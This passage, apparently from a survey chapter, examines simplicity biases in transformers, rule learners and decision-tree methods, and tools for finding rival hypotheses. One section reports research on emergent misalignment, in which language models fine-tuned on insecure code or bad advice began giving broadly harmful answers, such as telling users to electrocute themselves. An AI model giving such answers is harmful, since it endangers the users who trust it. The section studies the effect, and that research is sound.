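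The proof is about sensitivity, the number of inputs in a case that would each change the answer if flipped. Every case has a sensitivity of 1 under the first-input rule, while most have a sensitivity of 0 under majority, because flipping one input changes the result only when the vote is nearly tied. Kövér and colleagues show that, on long inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many low-sensitivity cases. Functions with too few zero-sensitivity cases occupy no volume in the space of weights, so random starting weights won't produce them. The theorem requires one set of weights to handle inputs of every length with a fixed margin of confidence, so it doesn't rule out a transformer learning the first-input rule on a form with 15 columns.

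In some transformers, the order of the columns also matters. Abbe and colleagues tested transformers with causal attention, in which each position can draw only on earlier positions, and without the usual position labels. The target was the product of two of the 16 inputs, one of which was always +1 during training. For most placements of these two inputs, the networks ignored the constant one, as expected from the low-degree preference. When the relevant inputs came first and second and the first was constant, the networks put a weight of 0.45 on the second input alone and 0.55 on the product. If the constant input then changes to −1, these contributions nearly cancel, so the output is close to zero. Rearranging the columns can therefore change such a network's answer, even though it doesn't change the size of a rule.

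### Short programs for transformers

If an architecture acts like a vocabulary, we could measure simplicity for a transformer by program length in a language made of transformer operations. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, propose such a language, RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. Each operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. A program can change the value at each position separately or let each position collect information from earlier ones, but it can't contain loops or branches. RASP-L also forbids most arithmetic on positions, which transformers have trouble learning in a form that works for every input length.

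"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" suggests that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. The rule learner also chooses the shortest rule that fits, but its rules are written in a different language. In the paper's experiments, transformers trained on four tasks with short programs, including sorting and finding the most common symbol, also succeeded on inputs longer than those in training. Transformers trained on three tasks without short programs, including addition and parity, did not succeed on longer inputs.

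Part of this success comes from the design of RASP-L, which leaves out operations that the researchers expected to be hard for transformers. Their experiments with altered formats are stronger evidence. Addition has a shorter RASP-L program if the network writes the last digit first and markers identify matching digits. With this format, most networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. The networks failed on those sums when the digits were in the usual order, even with the same markers.

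Zhou and colleagues also devised a task on which RASP-L and minimum degree make different predictions. There are 20 inputs, and the correct output is 1 only if all of them are 1. In training, the last five inputs were always 1. Half the cases had all 20 inputs equal to 1, and each of the others had exactly one exception, among the first 15. In the test, the exception was always among the last five. The minimum-degree interpolator ignores inputs that never vary in training, so it would output 1 for every test case, even those with an exception. The transformer classified every test case correctly.

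Like the minimum-degree interpolator, a learner that minimizes rule size would fail. It would choose a rule with 15 conditions (16 literals) over one with 20 (21 literals), dropping the last five requirements just as it would drop a doctor's signature that appears on every record. In RASP-L, by contrast, searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line, and exempting the last five positions would take more code. A rule learner could also keep all 20 requirements if its background knowledge included the predicate "something is missing", because "permitted if nothing is missing" has only two literals.

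Abbe and colleagues reply that this is a boundary case, because every input affects the answer. They tested a transformer on the product of four inputs with one held constant in training. It almost recovered the full product when there were no other inputs, but switched to the lower-degree function after they added a few irrelevant ones. Another difference is that the transformer in the checklist experiment processed its inputs from left to right, while the main experiments on minimum degree used one that reads them all at once. The checklist result is a clear counterexample to minimum degree as a general law, but it doesn't establish that program length is the better guide on problems with many irrelevant inputs. Zhou and colleagues don't claim to cover every setting, and they report that the result doesn't hold for ordinary multilayer networks. They also think that finding the shortest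 RASP-L program for a given training set is probably intractable, which makes the idea hard to use for predictions.

### Inputs with more than two values

Minimum degree is also less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Suppose the hospital's form allows "undecided", coded as 0. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, studied the same mathematical task, with the product x₁x₂ as the target and at least one of the two inputs equal to 1 in every training case. The minimum-degree interpolator is still x₁ + x₂ − 1. At a moderate learning rate, however, the transformer consistently came very close to

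½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²),

which has degree 4.

The complicated-looking formula equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂ on all nine combinations of values. This is a natural way to extend "both consent" to three values, and it gives −1 when both parties refuse. The rule is very short in a language with a minimum operation, such as RASP-L. The result therefore fits the idea that transformers favor short RASP-L programs, although Pushkin and colleagues did not test that explanation.

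Their other results are mixed. With a learning rate ten times lower, the coefficients still hadn't settled after six million steps. On a different task, where the correct output was always 1 and the input x₁ never varied, the transformer did learn the minimum-degree interpolator, but some random-features models did not. One learned ⅖x₁ + ⅗, which equals 1 in training but changes when x₁ does. The researchers recovered the low-degree result for random-features models by coding the input values as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane. When there are two values, these points are +1 and −1.

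### Training a network to minimize description length

Abbe and colleagues think a preference for short descriptions might often suit reasoning tasks better than a preference for low degree. A developer can write a preference for short descriptions into a network's training objective. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) applies the MDL principle to networks, measuring the length of a list of connections and weights instead of a list of literals.

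Their code stores each weight as a fraction. The weight 1/10 gets a short code, while 0.02234 gets a long one because it equals 1117/50,000. Ordinary penalties on the size of weights would be lower for 0.02234 because it is smaller. Under those penalties, a network could also store a lot of memorized data in the digits of one small weight with little penalty, but doing so would raise its MDL cost.

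Gradient descent can't minimize this cost, because a tiny change in a weight can abruptly change the length of its code. The researchers instead used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with the best scores. They tested six artificial languages, including strings with equally many *a*s and *b*s, correctly matched parentheses and a small fragment of English. For each language, they started from a network that already predicted the next symbol perfectly and checked whether training kept it.

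With the MDL cost, the search kept the correct network or found a smaller one that was nearly as good. The perfect network for matched parentheses took 113 bits, and the search selected a network of the same length whose test loss was 0.1% above the best possible. With a penalty on squared weights instead, the network grew to 1,140 bits and its test loss was 10.7% above the best possible. With only a cap on total size, the excess was 15.1%. On the fragment of English, MDL cut the network from 870 bits to 414, and its test loss was 2.0% above the best possible, compared with 21.0% for the penalty on squared weights.

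These gaps were much smaller when the search could change only the weights, not the structure. For matched parentheses, no method then ended more than 1.3% above the best possible loss. The researchers also trained three of the perfect networks by gradient descent, with or without standard penalties, and all three drifted away from the correct solution.

Starting training from the right answer shows that the MDL cost does little to push the network away from it, but not that a search would find it. Abudy and colleagues note that earlier work with the same cost learned several languages perfectly from data but failed on one with nested parentheses and brackets, because the search couldn't find the solution. They also chose how to encode the weights and let the search use special activation functions that the perfect networks needed. These choices serve as the vocabulary here, and a different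 encoding or set of functions could give another network the shortest description.

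## Does the simpler hypothesis generalize better?

Networks and rule learners both tend to favor simple hypotheses, although they measure simplicity differently. People often defend this preference with Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simpler of two explanations. In 1999 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos distinguished two meanings of the razor, as do Hocquette and Cropper. The first is that we should choose the simpler of two hypotheses that are equally accurate on new cases, because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is that if two hypotheses fit the training data equally well, the simpler one is likely to be more accurate on new cases.

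Almost everyone agrees that simplicity is desirable. An ethics committee can check a three-literal consent rule in a minute, and would need much longer to check a hundred-literal rule that gave the same answers. But a learner that uses simplicity to choose between rival hypotheses relies on the claim that simpler hypotheses are more accurate on unseen data, which Hocquette and Cropper describe as generally incorrect.

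The no-free-lunch argument shows that this claim can't hold everywhere. The oatmeal example assumed that every labeling was equally likely, but Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* relies on a version without this assumption. In this version, every learning algorithm has some possible distribution of cases on which it will probably do badly. A learner that prefers short rules will therefore fail on some problems, but we can't tell from the theorem whether hospital records or photographs are among them.

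*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) takes a more favorable view of simplicity, arguing that generalizing well requires a "universal" inductive bias. It cites some signs that modern networks favor functions with short programs. For example, a network that fits the data and was found by random search is more likely to correspond to a narrow network, and small networks can directly encode small logic circuits. The paper leaves open whether the preference extends to all short programs.

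### Tests on logical rules

Webb (1996) ran an early test on decision trees, which classify a case using a series of questions about it. He took trees from a standard program and made them more complex without changing their performance on the training data. He chose the additions on the assumption that similar cases usually belong to the same class. Across a variety of common learning tasks, the more complex trees were more accurate on new cases on average, so choosing the simpler tree of each pair would have lowered average accuracy.

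Hocquette and Cropper tested simplicity in rule learning by running their extended version of Popper without a time limit, so that it always found a program with the lowest possible cost. They compared its seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks in 25 domains, including chess endgames, drug design and text editing.

Minimizing training errors alone gave a mean accuracy of 88% on unseen examples. Minimizing errors and then size gave 87%, and MDL gave 83%. The four cost functions that ranked one kind of error above the other did significantly worse.

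The comparison between 88% and 87% directly tests whether smaller programs are more accurate. Both cost functions select programs with the fewest possible training errors, but one breaks ties by taking the smallest program and the other takes whichever program the solver returns. If smaller programs were generally more accurate, minimizing size should have given the higher accuracy. Minimizing size did rank first or joint first in 15 of the 25 domains, more than any other cost function, which suggests frequent small gains and a few larger losses. The test doesn't show that long programs are better, since the solver wasn't set to prefer them.

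The effect of minimizing size depended on the domain:

| Errors minimized first | Domain | Change in accuracy from also minimizing size |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | Alzheimer's drug design | −4 points |
| All errors | Zendo, a game of guessing a secret rule | +1 point |
| All errors | Text editing | +2 points |
| False negatives, then false positives | Facts about sports players and teams | −8 points |
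| False negatives, then false positives | Text editing | +3 points |

In many other domains it made no difference. On list-processing tasks, for example, the longer programs merely contained redundant conditions.

Hocquette and Cropper found that minimizing size had a statistically significant effect on synthetic data but not on real data. They suggest that designers of synthetic datasets often build in a simple rule, which a preference for short programs helps to find. The text-editing tasks are a partial exception, because they came from real users. Minimizing size may have helped there because the system could learn recursive programs, which can be both short and general.

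With fewer than 10 positive examples, minimizing size improved accuracy and MDL did worst, but with more than 100, MDL did best. On one university dataset, MDL rejected a useful rule. The best rule under the errors-then-size cost had five literals and accepted five positive examples and two negative ones. It removed five errors but added two errors and five literals, so its MDL cost was 2 higher than that of having no rules, and MDL learned nothing.

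None of these tests involved distribution shift, so they don't show whether a shorter rule would hold up better when a hospital starts to see new kinds of patient.

### The number of hypotheses

Simplicity may also get credit for the effect of testing fewer hypotheses. Hocquette and Cropper cite research attributing overfitting, in which a learner fits accidents of its training data, to the number of hypotheses tested rather than their complexity. Suppose ten cases have labels set by coin flips. A single rule chosen in advance has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. If a learner tries 1,000 rules whose predictions are independent of one another, the chance that at least one matches is about 62%. These probabilities are the same whether the rules have three literals or thirty, but there are many more long rules to try, which is part of why they are riskier.

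Both defenders and critics of Occam's razor have appealed to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when training error is a good guide to error on new cases (*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, 2023). As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, the theorems are about the capacity of a class of models, which measures how flexibly the class can fit any possible training set. The class of straight-line boundaries between "yes" and "no" has a lower capacity than the class of quadratic curves, and the class of all polynomial curves has infinite capacity. If the capacity is finite, with enough examples every model in the class will probably have nearly the same error on the training data as on new cases from the same distribution. Lower capacity gives a stronger guarantee, although a very simple class may contain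 no good model.

Large networks have so much capacity that these bounds become vacuous. Many researchers therefore attribute the networks' success to the simplicity of the particular function that training selects, measured by the size of its weights or the length of its description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects such properties of a single model with accuracy on new cases. In their view, calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

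The Occam bound doesn't show that simpler rules generalize better, because it holds for any code fixed in advance, including one that gives the shortest codewords to complicated rules.

### Networks that need more complexity

As described earlier, weakening a network's preference for simple functions made it worse at learning simple targets. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for practical tasks where the usual preference hurts performance. They replaced the network's fixed nonlinear function with an adjustable curve fitted to each task, as in their later work on transformers. Each round of fitting used new starting weights and a new data split, so that the curve would suit the task and not just one network.

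On four datasets of small images, the learned activation functions were barely more accurate than ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended at a smoothed version of it, very similar to a function many networks already use. For classifying these images, the usual bias seems close to the best available.

The researchers then used the same images but had the networks predict the class as a number, so a network shown a handwritten 7 had to output a value near 7. This was harder for ReLU networks, and the learned curves clearly improved performance. To measure a network's complexity, the researchers moved in small steps along a straight line between two training images and added up the absolute changes in the output. When the networks predicted numbers, those that computed more complex functions were more accurate. When they classified the images, complexity and accuracy were not correlated.

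Tabular data, such as the hospital's records, gave mixed results. Networks often do worse than decision trees on tables, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 datasets, the learned curves eliminated the networks' disadvantage. But the best level of complexity varied between datasets. On some, simple functions were best and ReLU did quite well.

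Complexity doesn't fully explain the improvements either. On one image dataset, networks with ReLU and networks with learned activation functions had different accuracies at the same complexity. The comparison also favors the learned functions, because the researchers fitted them to each dataset while ReLU stayed the same. The results still show that a bias toward simplicity can be wrong for ordinary tasks.

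### Shortcuts and the amount of data

A preference for simplicity can do more damage under distribution shift. Harshay Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks can rely exclusively on the simplest feature that predicts the answer. If most photographs of water birds show water, for instance, a network may learn to recognize water and then misclassify a duck in a field.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use MDL to predict when this will happen. Their idealized learner chooses the model p with the lowest value of

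L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits wasted on each label by using p instead of the true probabilities. The description has a fixed cost, while the waste grows with every example. A larger training set can therefore justify a more complex model. The following figures are invented to show how the choice changes.

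| What the model uses | Bits to describe it | Bits wasted per label | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The background | 100 | 0.3 | below 1,500 |
| The bird's body | 400 | 0.1 | 1,500 to 20,000 |
| The bird and clues to where the photo was taken | 2,400 | 0 | above 20,000 |

A learner that prefers simple hypotheses takes the shortcut when it has few photographs. With more, it has enough data to justify learning what water birds look like. With more still, it learns to recognize each location and relies on which birds it has seen there, which may mislead it at a new location. The preference for simplicity therefore hurts generalization when photographs are few, but with a moderate number it keeps the learner from relying on specific locations.

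Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as below or above 5. The digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue. A watermark was highly predictive, but a network had to memorize many arbitrary patterns to use it. As the training data increased, the networks switched between features in the same way as the best compressors.

The consent records could have the same effect as the photographs. If they come from three wards with different habits, a network trained on enough of them might learn to recognize each ward and copy its habits, which would help little in a fourth ward. Collecting more records from the same three wards could then make the network worse at its intended job.

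### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

Fine-tuned language models may be a case where the simpler hypothesis is the more dangerous one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with many other kinds of data.

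If every training example contains bad financial advice, "give bad advice about money" and "give bad advice" both fit. As a logical rule, the broad version has one fewer condition. No training example shows good advice on another subject, so a learner that minimized rule size would drop the condition about money, just as it dropped the doctor's signature.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and broad solutions in language models and found the broad solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one still fits when the weights are disturbed. Efficiency resembles staying close to the starting weights, as gradient descent does in the idealized networks described earlier.

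Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule during fine-tuning. They trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice and looked for runs that fit the training data at least as well as others but behaved much better on unrelated questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of the 29 schedules produced such a run. Apparent differences between runs shrank as the researchers asked more questions. The search covered one model and one dataset, and a different method might still find a narrow solution.

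Another of their results doesn't fit the explanation based on a shorter rule. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some, and they contained no bad advice to generalize from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment may partly involve forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier safety training.

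Domingues and colleagues write that the cause remains contested. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned "persona" already present in the model, while others attribute the misalignment to the intent implied by the data or to the training process. The evidence for each explanation comes from different models and datasets, so nobody has been able to test them against one another. Many studies also measure misalignment with fifty questions or fewer, and their results depend on which language model grades the answers.

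To improve the measurements, Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehavior. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, which suggests that the bad answers were responsible and makes the chemistry result harder to explain. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, so a single rule such as "behave badly" is too crude a description of what they learned. They used only one random seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of the differences between models could be due to chance.

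### Telling preferences from mistakes

Preferring the simpler hypothesis has a further problem when the aim is to learn what people value. Suppose hospital staff sometimes operate with only the family's consent. They may believe this is enough, or they may believe it isn't but give in to insistent relatives. A program could predict their behavior perfectly without showing which explanation is right.

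In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that a preference for simple explanations can't settle such questions. They divided behavior into a reward function R, which describes what a person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R). Many pairs of planner and reward give the same behavior, including these:

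- a planner that pursues its reward perfectly, with a reward for doing exactly what the person does
- a planner that always does the opposite of what its reward recommends, with the sign of that reward reversed
- a planner that ignores its reward and simply produces the behavior, with a reward of zero

On these accounts, the staff never make mistakes, always do the opposite of what they want, or want nothing.

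Let K be the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior. Any pair that explains the behavior can also produce it, so no pair is shorter than K by more than a fixed constant. The three pairs above are longer than K by at most another constant, because each adds only a few lines to the program for the behavior. They are therefore almost as simple as an explanation can be. The correct pair also has to specify where the person's preferences end and their mistakes begin, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need additional assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

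Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that this argument would prove too much. Physicists also divide what they observe into laws of nature and initial conditions, and trivial divisions exist there too, yet most of us think simplicity helps physicists find the laws. The proof also ignores constant differences in length, and the correct pair could be the shortest by such a difference.

These replies weaken the claim that the simplest pair must be wrong, but they don't show that it will be right. Physicists can test a proposed law under new starting conditions, but no new situation can distinguish two pairs that always produce the same behavior, so the underdetermination is permanent. Asking the staff what they want doesn't fully solve the problem either, because their answers are also behavior and may also contain mistakes.

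### Is choosing a bias a value judgment?

If the examples don't determine the rule, someone has to choose a bias to settle it. Some philosophers conclude that machine learning inevitably depends on moral or social values. Sterkenburg discusses two versions of this argument. Gabbrielle Johnson argues that every learner needs criteria beyond the data, such as simplicity, and that the reasons for adopting those criteria are partly social or political. Ravit Dotan argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that accuracy alone can't justify one bias over another without assumptions about the problem, and that moral and social values are therefore natural candidates for helping to justify the choice.

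Sterkenburg thinks both arguments are hasty, because a designer can choose a bias based on beliefs about the subject. His main example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from zip codes. They assumed that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in other parts, and they designed the network around this factual belief to make it more accurate. They made other choices for practical reasons. For example, they trained the network to minimize squared error because gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of wrong answers. Sterkenburg concludes that designers always have both kinds of reason and that neither reduces to the other.

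The two are harder to separate in the consent example. A designer can have evidence about which digit someone meant to write without making a moral judgment. A designer who favors rules that require the patient's consent is also acting on a belief about the subject, but that belief is moral. Choosing the shortest rule doesn't avoid this, because the vocabulary determines which rule is shortest.

How to weigh different errors is also a value judgment, and it can unexpectedly change what the program learns. Suppose the hospital sets its rule learner to minimize false positives first, and one case is wrongly labeled "forbidden" even though both the patient and the family consented. Every rule the learner can build from the two consent predicates permits that case, so the only program with no false positives is the empty one, which forbids every procedure. Hocquette and Cropper saw learners with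 this priority return the empty program on two real datasets with noisy labels.

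## Finding rival rules in a logic learner

A learner that prefers short or accurate rules can still choose the wrong one, so the hospital would want to know which rival hypotheses its learner passed over. The simplest way to check an explicit rule is to read it. "Permitted if the two agree" is short enough that a doctor may notice what it implies when a patient and their relatives both refuse. But the doctor has to think of that case, and reading one rule doesn't reveal which others fit the same examples. Software can help find both the cases and the rival rules.

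### Version spaces

In 1977 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed that a learner should track every hypothesis in its language that fits the examples. He called this set the version space. The learner can store only the most general and most specific members instead of the whole set, because any rule between them also fits. A new positive example can make the specific boundary more general, and a negative one can make the general boundary more specific.

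Suppose the hospital's form has columns for the patient's consent, the family's consent and whether the two agree, and a rule is a single list of conditions that must all hold. Five rules fit the three original examples:

- the two agree
- the patient and the family consent
- the patient consents and the two agree
- the family consents and the two agree
- all three conditions hold

The last four rules are equivalent, since any two of the conditions imply the third. Only the first rule permits the procedure when neither party consents. If every rule in the version space gives the same answer for a new case, and the right rule is among them, that answer must be correct. If the rules give different answers, the examples don't determine which answer is correct.

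A learner doesn't need to store the boundaries. According to *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, it can do most version-space reasoning directly from the examples if it can quickly check whether any rule in its language fits a given set of examples. To test a new case, it adds the case to the examples with the label "permitted" and looks for a rule that fits them all. It then changes the label to "forbidden" and looks again. If it finds a rule both times, the case is undetermined. "Neither consents" is undetermined by this test.

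The result depends on the rule language. If the form has only the two consent columns, "both consent" is the only rule of the same kind left in the version space, so every case looks settled. A classic version space is also vulnerable to mislabeled examples. It keeps only rules that fit every example, so one wrong label can eliminate the right rule.

### Listing every rule that scores well

Some ILP systems can use answer set programming to list the hypotheses that fit the examples. In this approach, the user describes a problem as logical constraints, and a solver returns "answer sets", each of which represents a solution. Cropper and Dumančić describe one such system, ASPAL, as among the simplest in ILP. It generates every rule that the language bias allows, gives each an identifier, and uses the solver to find a smallest subset that fits the examples. *Inductive general game playing* (2019)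 explains that a related system, ILASP, translates the learning task so that the best answer sets correspond to the shortest hypotheses. To list all of these hypotheses, the solver can record one, add a constraint that excludes it, and search for another of the same length until none remain.

This procedure would return both tied rules on the records in which the patient and family always gave the same answer. But tied rules aren't always rivals. In *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (2015), Law, Russo and Broda used ILASP2 to learn an academic's preferences for scheduling interviews. One optimal hypothesis penalized interviews for course c1, and another penalized interviews that were not for course c2. The hypotheses were equivalent because every slot in the example belonged to one of the two courses. They would become rivals if the department added a third course.

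Listing only the shortest rules can also miss an important rival. With agreement as a third column, "the two agree" is the shortest rule, so the list leaves out "both consent", which the hospital wants. The user also has to ask for rules that are nearly as short.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, did this for decision trees. The statistician Leo Breiman had used the name "Rashomon effect" for the fact that many different models can explain the same data well. A tree's score is

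(share of training examples it gets wrong) + λ × (number of leaves),

where the leaves are the endpoints at which the tree gives an answer and λ is the price of a leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is at most 1 + ε times the best score. Setting ε to 0.02, for instance, admits trees within 2% of the best.

There are more than 9 × 10^20 trees of depth at most four on ten yes-or-no features, too many to check one at a time. The researchers' method, TreeFARMS, builds trees in stages and calculates the best score that each unfinished tree could still reach. Suppose the best score is 0.10, ε is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, so the limit is 0.11. Suppose also that an unfinished tree has three leaves, and the ones it will not split further already get 9 of 100 examples wrong. Even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes, the score will be at least 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12. This is above the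 limit, so TreeFARMS can discard every tree that extends this one. It tightens the calculation by also counting unavoidable errors, which occur when examples with identical features have different labels.

Xin and colleagues compared TreeFARMS with four methods that produce varied trees, either by sampling from a Bayesian model or by training on many subsets of the data. On the Monk2 dataset, TreeFARMS found about 10^8 trees in the Rashomon set in 46 seconds. In that time, the Bayesian method found 488 distinct trees and the others found about 20,000. Most of the trees from the four methods scored too badly to belong to the set. A search for rivals that relies on retraining can therefore miss nearly all of them, and nobody would know without a complete list.

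A count of trees can overstate the number of rivals, since two trees may apply the same tests in a different order. Nobody can read 10^8 trees, so the user also needs summaries. Xin and colleagues measured how much each tree relied on each feature and reported the lowest and highest values. In survey data about who would accept a coupon for a bar, every good tree relied most on how often people already went to bars. A similar summary would show a hospital whether any high-scoring rule ignores the patient's consent.

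A complete list also helps to show how much the result depends on particular records. Xin and colleagues prove that if the user removes a share k of the examples, the tree that is best on the remainder is already in the original Rashomon set whenever

ε ≥ 2k / (best score on all the examples).

If one ward supplied 1% of the hospital's records and the best score is 0.2, then ε = 0.1 is enough. The hospital could search the list and find the tree it would have chosen without that ward's records.

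*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) applies the idea to sets of rules, which are closer to ILP programs. It starts from a fixed collection of candidate rules and finds combinations whose objective value is below a limit. It either lists them all or samples them almost uniformly at random. The Rashomon ratio is the size of the Rashomon set divided by the total number of models. Of the 16 complete labelings of the four consent cases, 2 fit the examples, so the ratio is one in eight.

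### Constructing a case on which two rules differ

A solver can find a rival rule without listing the other rivals. Given the learner's rule, it searches simultaneously for a second rule that fits all the examples and a case where the two rules give different answers. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, call this case a distinguishing input.

For the consent example, the solver has to find a rule r and a case x that satisfy four constraints:

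- r permits the procedure when both consent
- r forbids it when only the patient consents
- r forbids it when only the family consents
- r and "both consent" give different answers for x

If the language allows the agreement rule, the solver returns that rule together with the case "neither consents". Someone at the hospital then labels the case. The label "forbidden" eliminates the agreement rule, and "permitted" eliminates the rule "both consent". When the solver runs again with the labeled case as a fourth example, it finds no solution, which proves that every remaining rule in the language gives the same answers.

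In *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010) built a system of this kind to write short programs without loops. One application was to simplify malware written to hide what it does. An analyst can easily get labels by running the malware on any chosen input, but it is hard to prove that a simpler program matches it on every input. The system uses distinguishing inputs to eliminate wrong candidates quickly, and needs the difficult proof only when a single candidate is left.

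The solver also needs constraints that rule out impossible cases. If it treats agreement as an unrelated column, it may return a case in which the patient and the family both consent but agreement is "no". No ethicist can label that case. Adding the definition of agreement to the constraints prevents this.

Solvers can check a rule against a stated requirement in much the same way. To check that no procedure goes ahead without the patient's consent, a solver looks for a case where the rule permits the procedure but the patient refuses. It finds none for "both consent", but for "the two agree" it finds the case where neither consents. Such checks are NP-hard in general, for both logic programs and neural networks, so no known method is fast on every problem, but they are often easy in practice for the rules that ILP systems usually produce. The hospital could also add the requirement to the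 background knowledge, so that a learner that respects all its constraints would only produce rules that meet it. Both approaches require somebody to think of the requirement first, whereas the search for a distinguishing input can find a case that nobody had considered.

### Choosing which case to ask about

If each answer eliminates half of the remaining candidates, about log₂ N answers are enough to reduce N candidates to one. Choosing between two consent rules takes one answer, and choosing among 1,000 takes about ten.

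This efficiency depends on the language bias. Without any restriction on the rules, an answer about one case gives no information about the others, so the learner has to ask about every missing case and saves no labels.

Questions may not split even a small set of candidates evenly. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 wards and knows that its rule either has no exceptions or has an exception in exactly one ward. That makes 1,001 candidates, so about ten questions (log₂ 1,001) would be enough if each one halved the set. But a question about one ward eliminates only one candidate unless it hits the exception, so confirming that there are no exceptions takes 1,000 questions. A set's teaching dimension is the number of labeled cases that a helpful teacher would need, in the worst case, to identify a rule in the set. Here it is 1,000. Jha and Seshia prove that the teaching dimension is also a lower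 bound on the number of counterexamples needed by a related method, in which a verifier supplies cases that the current program gets wrong.

Some questions also cost more to answer than others. The best-known ILP system that chose its own questions was the Robot Scientist, which King, Whelan and colleagues (2004) described in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist*. It tried to work out what individual yeast genes do, using strains that each lacked one gene and could not grow on a basic medium. Adding the right chemical lets such a strain grow again, which helps identify the reaction that the missing gene supports. Each hypothesis linked a gene to an enzyme in the pathway that makes three amino acids. A logical model of the pathway predicted growth whenever there was a route from the supplied chemicals to all three amino acids.

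Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the design. For each of eight genes, the robot could add one or two of nine chemicals at a time, so 360 experiments were possible. Running all of them would have taken more than 180 days. The researchers allowed five rounds for each gene and compared three strategies: choosing experiments at random, by lowest price, or by expected total cost.

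The third strategy gave each hypothesis h a probability p(h). King, Young and colleagues (2005), in *The Robot Scientist Project*, estimate the total cost of starting with an experiment t as

C + p × M × J(hypotheses left if the yeast grows) + (1 − p) × M × J(hypotheses left if it doesn't).

C is the price of t, p is the probability of growth, and M is the average price of the other experiments. J estimates how many more experiments the robot will need:

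J = −Σ p(h)⌊log₂ p(h)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down and the probabilities of the remaining hypotheses add up to 1.

Suppose eight hypotheses are equally likely and M is £10. An experiment that costs £10 and splits them into two groups of four has an expected total cost of 10 + 10 × 2 = £30. An experiment that costs £5 but splits them into groups of one and seven has an expected total cost of 5 + ⅞ × 10 × 3 = £31.25. The strategy therefore picks the £10 experiment. Finding the best complete series of experiments is NP-hard, so the researchers used an approximation.

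Experiments chosen by this strategy cost a third as much as those chosen cheapest-first and a hundredth as much as those chosen at random, and King and colleagues found the strategy competitive with human performance. These results are good given that the robot's growth measurements had about 25% noise, mostly from contamination, and a wrong reading can count against the right hypothesis. However, the task was to rediscover known biology, and the researchers had fitted the logical model to existing knowledge of the pathway.

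For five of the eight genes, between two and four enzymes remained possible. Aberystwyth University explains that the chemicals needed to rule out more were not available. A case that distinguishes rival rules is useful only if someone can obtain its label. In *The Use of AI-Robotic Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Gower, Korovin and colleagues (2024) argue that a robot scientist's theory should be simple enough to generate only hypotheses that its equipment can test, since other hypotheses lead to inaction. They attribute part of the robot Adam's success to this restriction. The restriction keeps the search practical, but it doesn't refute the untestable rivals it excludes.

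### Combining rules instead of eliminating them

When nobody can supply more labels, a learner could let several rules vote. Liu and Cropper (2025), in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles*, built such an ensemble from a single run of Popper. Whenever Popper finds a hypothesis that costs no more than the best one so far, their method saves it. After an hour, each saved hypothesis gets a weight proportional to

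(share of training examples it gets right)² × e^(−0.0017 × MDL cost).

The weights are scaled to add up to 1, and the ensemble outputs "yes" if the hypotheses that output "yes" have a combined weight of at least one half.

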